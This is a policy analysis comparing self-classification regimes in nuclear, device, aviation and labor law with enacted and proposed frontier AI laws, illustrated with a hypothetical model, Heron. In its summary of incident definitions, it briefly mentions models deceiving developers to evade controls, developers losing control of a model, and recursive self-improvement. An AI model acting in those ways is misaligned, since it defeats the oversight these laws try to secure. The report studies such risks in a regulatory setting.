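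The NRC's chairman expected the commission to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One*. The agency has been losing staff, and FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quoted a commissioner who complained to Congress that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". Letting operators classify more of their own changes saves reviewers' time but makes the remaining inspections more important.

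### Medical devices

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer needs a new submission if it later makes a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change to the device's intended use. In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device* (2017), FDA acknowledges that it has been trying to clarify which changes require a new submission almost since Congress created the system in 1976.

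The FDA has conceded that the terms "significantly" and "major" are subjective and sometimes lead to different interpretations. It issued guidance in 1997 and tried to update it in 2011, but the draft caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start again, as the National Law Review recounts. The 2017 guidance, which the FDA said was not meant to change policy significantly, lets the manufacturer make the first decision about whether a change needs a new submission. According to JD Supra's summary, the manufacturer assesses the risks of the change, including unintended ones, and will probably need a new submission if it finds a new risk or a significantly altered one. For some changes, the FDA relies on its general quality-control rules and requires no submission.

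A manufacturer and the FDA can disagree about whether a redesigned device needs review, as they did over a duodenoscope, which doctors pass through a patient's mouth into the small intestine. In 2010 Olympus began selling a model with a sealed channel around the wire that controls its tip, and decided that the new design did not require a submission to the FDA. About four years later the FDA told the company that it did. Olympus applied, but the scope stayed on the market while the FDA considered the application. By then hospitals were tracing outbreaks of drug-resistant infections to scopes of this kind, which were extremely hard to clean. *Preventable Tragedies*, a 2016 report by Democratic staff of the US Senate's health committee, linked sealed-channel scopes to at least 250 infections worldwide between 2012 and 2015.

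The FDA cleared a modified version of the duodenoscope in January 2016. An earlier review might not have prevented the outbreaks, since studies the agency ordered were still finding dangerous bacteria on some cleaned duodenoscopes in 2018. But it would have given someone outside the company a reason to ask for evidence about cleaning before thousands of patients were exposed.

The trigger is harder to apply to software because software changes so often. In December 2022 Congress authorized an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission. In its December 2024 final guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing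 them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new types of scanner if each version still finds 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises false alarms for at most 10% of healthy patients. The company could immediately release a version that finds 96% and meets the false-alarm limit. A version that finds 93% would fall outside the plan, and so would one that also looks for tumors, because the device must keep its intended use. The FDA can also require the company to notify people if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

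The plan prevents many disputes about which changes are significant, because the company and the agency settle the question before either knows which updates will be commercially attractive. A developer could do something similar for Heron's routine updates. But the company still runs the tests and decides whether an update has passed, so the arrangement works only if the company can't quietly make the test set easier.

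### Aircraft

Under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulations, a design change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. For a minor change, the manufacturer can use an approval method that the FAA has accepted, without first submitting technical data. For a major change, it must show that the changed aircraft complies with the applicable standards. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate, the basic approval for a model of aircraft. Boeing's 737 MAX did not need one and was legally a modified version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967.

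American aviation law also separates whether approval is needed from who gives it. Congress lets the FAA delegate certification work to private people, including the manufacturer's own employees. Boeing has had a unit of such employees since 2009. Boeing pays them, but they act for the FAA when they find that a design complies. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to this unit. By November 2016, near the end of the process, it had delegated 79 of 91.

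The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing presented it as an addition to an existing system. In an internal record from 2013, which a US House committee later published, Boeing employees warned that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low-speed flight and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far as before. A faulty reading from a single sensor could activate it. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

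The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had not kept the certification documents up to date as the design changed, and nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The House committee's final report in 2020 described cases where these employees did not pass on important information. It also criticized FAA managers for sometimes overruling their own technical experts in Boeing's favor. More direct government review would therefore have helped only if the agency had known what had changed and listened to its engineers.

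A law signed on October 5, 2018, just over three weeks before the first crash, required the FAA to delegate more fully to units like Boeing's. In December 2020, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act returned some of that authority to the FAA. The agency must now itself check the assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating findings of compliance for any airliner feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Routine tasks are exempt. Manufacturers must also disclose systems that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and the FAA must approve the individuals who join a manufacturer's certification unit.

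This correction was narrow, since Congress kept delegation and the FAA can hand back the remaining work once it has checked the assumptions about pilots. The disclosure rule may matter more, because an agency can't choose to review a system itself if it doesn't know about it. After the second crash, the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, but in September 2025 it allowed the company to issue some of them again.

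### Labor

The National Labor Relations Act requires a unionized employer to bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment" but does not define the phrase. The employer has to negotiate in good faith but does not have to agree, and it can generally go ahead once talks reach a genuine deadlock. This is closer to having to answer a reviewer's findings than to needing prior approval.

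In *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), the Supreme Court divided subjects of bargaining into mandatory and permissive. Each side must bargain over mandatory subjects and may hold out for what it wants. Either side can raise a permissive subject, but neither can insist on it as a condition of signing a contract. The company had refused to sign any contract without two clauses. One required employees to vote on the employer's final offer before a strike, and the other recognized a local union in place of the national union that the workers had chosen. The Court held that both clauses were permissive because neither concerned the terms and conditions of employment.

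It was harder to settle whether employers had to bargain over management decisions that eliminated jobs. In 1959 Fibreboard, a manufacturer, told the union at its plant in Emeryville, California, that it would hire a contractor to do the maintenance work. The National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the act, first decided that the company had no duty to bargain over this, but reversed itself in 1962 after its membership had changed. In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964) the Supreme Court upheld the second decision. It reasoned that the contractor's employees would do the same work in the same plant, and that the company wanted to save on labor costs, which a union could negotiate about. The Court also upheld an order to restart the maintenance operation and reinstate the workers with back pay. Justice Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately that the duty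 to bargain did not extend to decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as investing in labor-saving machinery or liquidating a business.

Seventeen years later, the Court adopted much of that reasoning in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), which sorted management decisions into three groups. Employers can make choices about advertising or finance alone, because these affect jobs only indirectly. They must bargain over rules about layoffs and workloads, which are almost entirely about employment. The third group includes closing part of a business, which directly affects jobs but depends on whether the operation is profitable. The Court required bargaining over such decisions only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. First National Maintenance had ended a contract to clean a nursing home after a dispute over fees and dismissed the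 35 employees who worked there. The Court found that the burden outweighed the benefit, so the company did not have to bargain over its decision to end the contract.

The employer still had to bargain over the effects of the closure, such as severance pay, early enough for the talks to be meaningful. A legislator could divide some AI decisions the same way, leaving the developer free to release a model but requiring outside review of its plan for dealing with the consequences.

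The balancing test did not fully settle which decisions employers had to bargain over. In *Otis Elevator* (1984), the Board decided that an employer had to bargain over moving work only if the decision turned on labor costs. In *Dubuque Packing* (1991), it adopted a test more favorable to unions. Moving work now presumptively requires bargaining unless the operation itself changes fundamentally. The employer can rebut that presumption by showing, for example, that the union could not have offered enough to change the employer's decision. The statute's nine words stayed the same throughout, and employers still needed a lawyer to tell them which decisions those words covered.

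### Who sorts the cases and who checks

The four systems have more in common in who classifies a decision than in what the law requires afterwards.

| Field | First classification | Check on it | What caused revision | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | The operator, in a written evaluation | NRC inspectors, who sample the evaluations | Disputes over wording, then a presidential order to reform licensing | The plant's safety analysis report and dose limits |
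| Medical devices | The manufacturer, after a risk assessment | The FDA, often after the device is on sale | Industry protest, Congress and frequently updated software | The cleared device and its intended use |
| Aircraft | The manufacturer, often through employees who act for the FAA | FAA engineers, who rely on what the manufacturer discloses | Two fatal crashes | The certified design and airworthiness standards |
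| Labor | The employer | The Board and the courts, after somebody complains | Lawsuits and changes in the Board's membership | Existing pay and working conditions |

Companies classify their own decisions because nobody else could keep up with the volume. San Onofre, the Olympus scope and MCAS are famous because they ended badly. Operators have also replaced thousands of valves without incident, and nobody writes reports about those, so the famous failures do not prove that companies usually classify badly. They do show where the arrangement is weak. Edison did not know about its design error, Olympus read a vague word in its own favor, and Boeing had a commercial reason to describe a new function as an old one. A clearer rule or a more candid company would have helped only in the Olympus and Boeing cases.

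The checks also depend on different people noticing a mistake. A union knows when its members have lost their jobs and has every reason to complain, but a patient with an infection doesn't know whether the manufacturer should have filed a form in 2010. People at risk from a misclassified frontier AI update would be closer to the patient's position, since they would rarely know about the error. An AI law that lets developers classify their own changes would therefore need something like the NRC's written evaluations, along with inspectors who read enough of them to catch mistakes.

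### Where the comparisons with AI fail

Nuclear law has the most precise test, but it is the hardest to apply to AI. "More than a minimal increase" has a meaning only because the NRC has already accepted an analysis of particular accidents and set limits on the resulting doses. No government has accepted an equivalent analysis for a frontier model. The closest equivalent is the developer's own risk report, which the developer can rewrite. Engineers can also usually work out which reactor systems a new pump will affect, while further training can change a model's behavior in areas the developer did not intend to change.

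The device rules depend on a narrow intended use. A stroke detector has one job, so a fixed set of scans can show whether a new version does it better or worse. Heron writes code, answers questions and operates computers, and its users keep finding new uses for it. A change control plan could still cover a defined part of its behavior, such as how often its filters let through requests for help with biological weapons. But the plan could not rule out an update adding a dangerous ability that the tests don't cover.

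Aviation has airworthiness standards based on lessons from a century of crashes, and the FAA had the authority to certify aircraft before it delegated part of that authority to Boeing. Legislators regulating AI would be delegating judgments that no public body has yet learned to make. A government agency that has never assessed a frontier model itself will struggle to tell whether a developer's employees are doing so properly.

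Labor law fails as a model for other reasons. Bargaining is between two parties with opposing interests who both know the workplace, and neither has to determine what is safe. The remedies also depend on being able to correct a wrong decision. The Board could order Fibreboard to reinstate its maintenance workers, but a court could not recover Heron's weights after their release.

A statute could create part of the missing baseline by making the risk assessment that an outside reviewer last accepted the reference point for later changes. It could require review before the developer changes the model or the assessment in a way that weakens the assessment's conclusions. Heron's developer could not then raise its cyber threshold in May and measure the September update against the new figure. The law could also limit the total change since the last full review, to prevent the slow erosion possible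 under the nuclear formula. Reviewers could then tell whether Heron had become more dangerous than the version last accepted, but not whether that version had been safe enough, because nobody has agreed on the equivalent of a dose limit.

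## What enacted AI laws require

Without an agreed safety limit, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mostly require developers to write, publish and follow their own limits. The European Union has gone further and given a regulator the power to test a model and order it off the market. As of early December 2026, only the California law and the EU rules are in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and the main duties in Illinois start a year later.

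### California

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since the start of 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that exceed set thresholds for computing power and revenue. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York and Illinois later used the same core template for their own laws, so Heron's developer would face most of the following requirements in all three states.

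SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, outside evaluators, internal use, and how the company reviews its risk assessments before a release. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. Heron's developer could set its cyber threshold at any level, and it could probably satisfy the clause on outside evaluators by writing that it hires them when it sees a need.

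A company's duty to follow its safety framework matters more than its duty to publish one. Before 2026, frameworks were voluntary promises, and the most likely penalty for breaking one was bad press. In California, a company that breaks its framework now risks a fine, which also gives companies a reason to promise less.

A developer can change its framework at any time. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Suppose Heron's developer raised its cyber threshold on May 20 and gave the model to security firms on June 1. It could wait until June 19 to publish the change. A careful reader might notice the new threshold earlier, because the developer would also have to publish a transparency report by the day of release.

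For a large developer, that report includes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The developer can lawfully report that no third-party evaluators were involved. Releasing open weights requires the same report as releasing a hosted model.

A "substantially modified" version of a model needs a new report. The company must explain in its framework how it decides which updates are substantial, but no official checks the decision in advance. Heron's developer would therefore be the first to decide whether the September update is substantial, much as a device manufacturer does under the FDA's rules.

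SB 53 requires the developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The developer could use Heron internally for three months before the state heard about it, and the law gives the state no power to object to the summary.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the definition is narrower than the name suggests. It covers four events:

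- someone gains unauthorized access to the weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

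The developer has 15 days to report an incident. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

A spy could copy Heron's weights, and the developer wouldn't have to report it until somebody got hurt. The hospital break-in in October probably wouldn't qualify either. A cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and a criminal was directing this one. The harm would also have to exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It is strange for the law to require so little reporting, since a report takes the developer little effort.

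SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. Whistleblowing is the main way the state could receive evidence that a company did not choose to send.

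Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The law gives no official the power to test a model, delay it or withdraw it. The legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

### New York

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats most of SB 53 but is stricter in a few places. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects in their frameworks, must report incidents within 72 hours, and need the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. Fines can reach $3 million for a repeat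 violation.

In other respects, New York requires less than California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act has no whistleblower protections and does not require an outside audit.

New York also has a requirement that resembles a license. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of running the system. The statement must list the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people the state can contact. The office that receives it can ask for more information, but the act does not authorize the office to turn a developer away because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

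That office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can also make rules. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers provide information after an incident or send it their frameworks. New York could therefore require considerably more disclosure without a new statute. The rulemaking clause does not mention audits or approval, so a rule requiring either would be open to challenge.

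### The Illinois audit

Illinois passed its law by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on July 6, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, combines California's whistleblower protections with New York's 72-hour deadline, disclosure statement and higher fines, and adds a provision that neither state has. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a significant step further than the other two laws.

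A large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. DLA Piper (2026) describes this as an audit of the section on safety frameworks. That section also requires developers to publish transparency reports and send internal-use summaries to the state, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them.

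The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The developer can insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies or notes. The auditor's report must:

- state whether the developer has substantially complied
- describe any material deviation, explain it and recommend improvements to the company's compliance procedures
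- assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out these duties and given them enough authority
- name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest
- explain the method and the information reviewed
- carry the lead auditor's signature

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still make those redactions. The act does not entitle officials to an unredacted copy, though the legislature evidently expected them to obtain one sometimes, because another clause exempts any unredacted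 copy in the state's hands from public records requests.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to independent verification. That is fair if verification means what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review, not an adequacy review. The auditor of Heron's developer would find that the company published its new cyber threshold and a justification on time. The act does not require the auditor to assess whether the new threshold was sensible or to test Heron, and the auditor does not decide whether the company may release a model. Because the audit is annual, Heron could be on the market for most of a year before an auditor looked at the paperwork behind its release.

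The ban on misleading statements might lead an auditor to look further into whether a developer's safety claims are true. If the developer wrote that Heron's filters were effective when its own tests had shown otherwise, the auditor could hardly report full compliance. But the act excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, which would cover many honest disagreements about how dangerous a model is.

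The act also does not require the developer to accept the report's recommendations or explain why it rejected them. A finding that the developer broke its own framework would, however, give the attorney general initial evidence for a case. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company that the act treats as large, with annual revenue just over $500 million, $3 million is about 0.6% of that revenue. Only the attorney general can sue under the act. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York also bars private lawsuits, while California lets covered employees sue over retaliation.

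The first audit results may take a while to appear, because the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day in 2028, and the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law requires independent audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" and its incident reporting. Read literally, this means federal auditors would have to examine two things that the Illinois auditor may never assess, which suggests that the drafters could imagine a stronger audit.

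### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that puts general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever it is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026) shows. Developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that includes today's frontier models, have extra duties. They must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, and try to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and the hardware they run on.

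Unlike the state laws, the AI Act requires an adequate level of cybersecurity, so a developer that followed a weak security plan would still be in breach. But the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the market, and may not cover a model used only inside the company.

The EU AI Act does not require developers to use outside evaluators. Developers who sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to doing their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least similarly safe, on that risk, to a reference model that meets the Code's conditions. The only other exception is for a developer that searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find a qualified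 evaluator. That developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception could become the more important one because the developer initially decides whether a new model is similarly safe, much as Edison did with its steam generators. The developer must still justify the exemption to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

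Signatories also promise to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable under criteria they set themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, states that codes of practice such as this one do not create a presumption of conformity. Developers can rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate, but signing it does not prove that they have obeyed the law. A company that refuses to sign must show that it complies by other means, which need not include outside evaluators.

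The Commission's powers are stronger. Its AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents it has received are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. Before requesting access to the model, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. If it then requests access, the company must provide it or face a fine, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before the duties began into compliance.

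*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request access to a model's source code, its weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which would prevent the developer from learning which tests to prepare for. No US state official has comparable powers.

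Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can then request that a company reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, a hundred times the largest penalty for a single violation in any of the three states.

The July rules also let the Commission order interim measures in an emergency, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and it has made a preliminary finding that the company has broken the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules entered into force on August 10, 2026.

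The 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as some uses of AI in hiring and biometric identification, until December 2027 or August 2028, but left the articles on evaluating and restricting general-purpose models unchanged. It also strengthened the AI Office's authority over products that a developer builds on its own model, such as Heron's coding assistant. The Office can inspect a company's EU premises, copy its records and question its staff about these products. Digital Policy Alert dates these powers to August 2, 2026.

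The amendment also makes the AI Office responsible for testing these products before they go on sale if they are high-risk and the AI Act requires a third-party assessment. This is full prior approval. But the requirement depends on what a product is for, so it could cover a biometric system built on Heron without covering Heron's ability to break into networks.

### Who decides on release

The table shows which degree of compulsion applies to the decisions Heron's developer made. "Audit" means the Illinois compliance audit, which is a limited form of submitting to review. "On demand" means the regulator chooses whether to use its power.

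| Decision | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, from 2027 or 2028 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start or continue a training run | Free | File company details | File company details | Report to government when the model qualifies |
| Protect the weights | Publish an approach and follow it | As California | As California, plus audit | Adequate security required; submit to review on demand |
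| Evaluate the model and apply thresholds | Publish an approach and follow it | As California | As California, plus audit | Evaluation required; submit to review on demand; Code signatories use outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Begin internal deployment | Report to government, normally every three months | As California | As California, plus audit | Unclear if the model stays in-house |
| Choose filters and monitoring methods | Publish an approach and follow it | As California | As California, plus audit | Free to choose methods that control the risk |
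| Release a hosted model | Publish a report | As California | As California, plus later audit | Submit to review on demand; obey a halt order |
| Release open weights | Same as a hosted model | Same as a hosted model | Same as a hosted model | Same as a hosted model |
| Update a released model | Publish a report if the change is substantial | As California | As California, plus later audit | Keep the risk assessment current; submit to review on demand |
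| Report a serious incident | Report to government within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Pause or withdraw a model | Free | Free | Free | Obey a halt order |
| Rewrite the safety framework | Publish with reasons within 30 days | As California | As California, plus audit | Code signatories report to government |

The three states' laws require a company to have a process, describe it and follow it, but a careless process can satisfy all three requirements. A common summary of enacted AI laws, that they compel a process and leave the release decision to the developer, therefore overstates how much these states require of the process.

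The summary is more accurate about release, but a company's own framework can limit what it may lawfully release. If Heron's framework required its filters to stop 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests before release, and they stopped only 97%, releasing it would violate all three states' laws once they apply. The developer could avoid the violation by first lowering the figure and publishing its reasons within 30 days, or it could release Heron anyway and pay the fine. If the model earned $5 million a day, delaying release by a day would cost more than the maximum fine for one violation.

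In the EU, the developer makes the first decision about releasing a model, but the European Commission can overrule it. In practice, developers still decide for most models, because they do not have to wait for the Commission's AI Office to examine a model before releasing it. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the Office normally receives the developer's full report on a model around the time of release, which leaves little time to prevent the release.

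The biggest gap between these laws and the tests set out earlier is that no enacted law requires prior approval for open weights, although the tests favored it.

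## What the 2026 federal proposals in the United States would make compulsory

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but by early December 2026 its members had several proposals before them that would go further than any state. Three were introduced bills and two were drafts:

- the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23 with four cosponsors
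- the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the same day
- the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat
- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican
- the AEGIS Act, a draft that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress

The federal proposals have little time left in this Congress. The House sent FRONTIER to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Any bill that has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors must start again in a Congress where Democrats will control both chambers. President Trump, who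 would have to sign any bill, has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

### Outside review without a veto

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require two layers of outside review. Every large developer would hire an independent third party each year to audit whether it had followed its own safety framework, much as in Illinois. The very largest developers would also have to retain a private "independent verification organization" to judge whether their framework and safeguards were good enough. Illinois has no such review. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organizations and set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

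Under the bill's unusual definition, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A reviewer of Heron would therefore have to weigh its benefits as well as its dangers, which comes close to judging whether the company should release it. But the definition compares only total benefits with total risk. Suppose Heron's expected benefits are worth $30 billion and its expected catastrophic harm is $20 billion. The developer would pass even if a $100 million filter could halve that harm. A rule requiring every safeguard worth its cost would make the developer install the filter.

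The verification organization would work continuously and report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to tell the organization what it was doing about each recommendation. The organization would then have seven days to say whether that was enough, and the company would have to send the government a summary of the exchange within 30 days of the original report. If the organization concluded that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have to report that within seven days. These requirements would cover internal use as well as release.

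The arrangement would cover several things that the state laws do not. When Heron's developer raised its cyber threshold in May, the reviewer could have said that the new one was too lax. In September, when an update let Heron work unattended, the Under Secretary could have ordered a special assessment. The developer could still have gone ahead both times. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to answer the reviewer or for misleading the government about the answer, but it does not list failing to carry out a recommendation as a violation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three leading bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

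The government's power to stop a model would be separate from the reviews. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A reviewer who found such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order against Heron on October 1, after the hospital break-in. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The order lapses on November 15 at the latest. To keep Heron offline longer, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on new findings. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but until the Secretary issues it, the developer can go to court only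 on constitutional grounds. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, twice what Heron earns in the earlier example, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill may let the government use this power earlier than either supporters or critics assume, since both treat it as a last-minute power. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of independent verification organizations, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material *chance* of disaster. Under a literal reading, the chance has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A court might well give the word "imminent" more weight than the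 definition does, so it would be better for Congress to specify whether the disaster itself must be near.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

Trahan has since reworked the bill. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the version she summarized on November 19 would let stricter state laws survive, and that she had still not published the full text ten days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That would bring outside scrutiny to one of the riskiest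 internal uses of a model like Heron, writing code for its own successor. Obernolte had not formally joined the revision by December 4.

The July bill had a warm reception, though the fullest collection of comments, *What They're Saying* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, naturally favors supporters. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but said it had flaws to fix. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought federal third-party evaluation would give the government real insight into the labs and how they use models internally. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation instead praised the bill as light-touch regulation that does not micromanage model development. OpenAI has also backed the bill.

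The reservations mostly concern details. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, wanted clearer auditing provisions and no gap between the end of state rules and the start of federal ones. Encode AI, an advocacy group, saw important unresolved issues but did not oppose the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation headlined its assessment *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

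Leicht and Hammond both have a point. The bill would give outsiders an unusually close view of the largest developers and let them say publicly that a company's safeguards are inadequate. That could matter a great deal to customers, insurers and courts. But a developer willing to take the criticism could still release its model, unless the danger was great enough for an emergency order.

### Permission before release or internal use

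Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it would rely on independent verification organizations for the examination and create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

Schiff gave his reasons in an October speech reported by MeriTalk. He argued that there was "too much profit motive" for companies to police themselves, and that a developer that slows down for safety risks falling behind its competitors. This is the competition argument from the earlier tests. An approval rule addresses that problem more fully than a disclosure rule because every domestic developer has to wait for approval.

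Requiring approval before every release would cover open weights, the most serious gap in the enacted laws. It would also cover hosted models, so reviewers would spend much of their time on releases that a halt order could deal with. Whether that is worthwhile depends heavily on how long approval takes. In the earlier example, a six-month delay cancelled nearly all of the benefit of review.

Approval at release also comes too late to prevent some harms. Heron's engineers began using the model in March, and its first customers received it in June. A developer subject only to a release rule could use an unapproved model internally for those three months, or indefinitely if it never sold the model.

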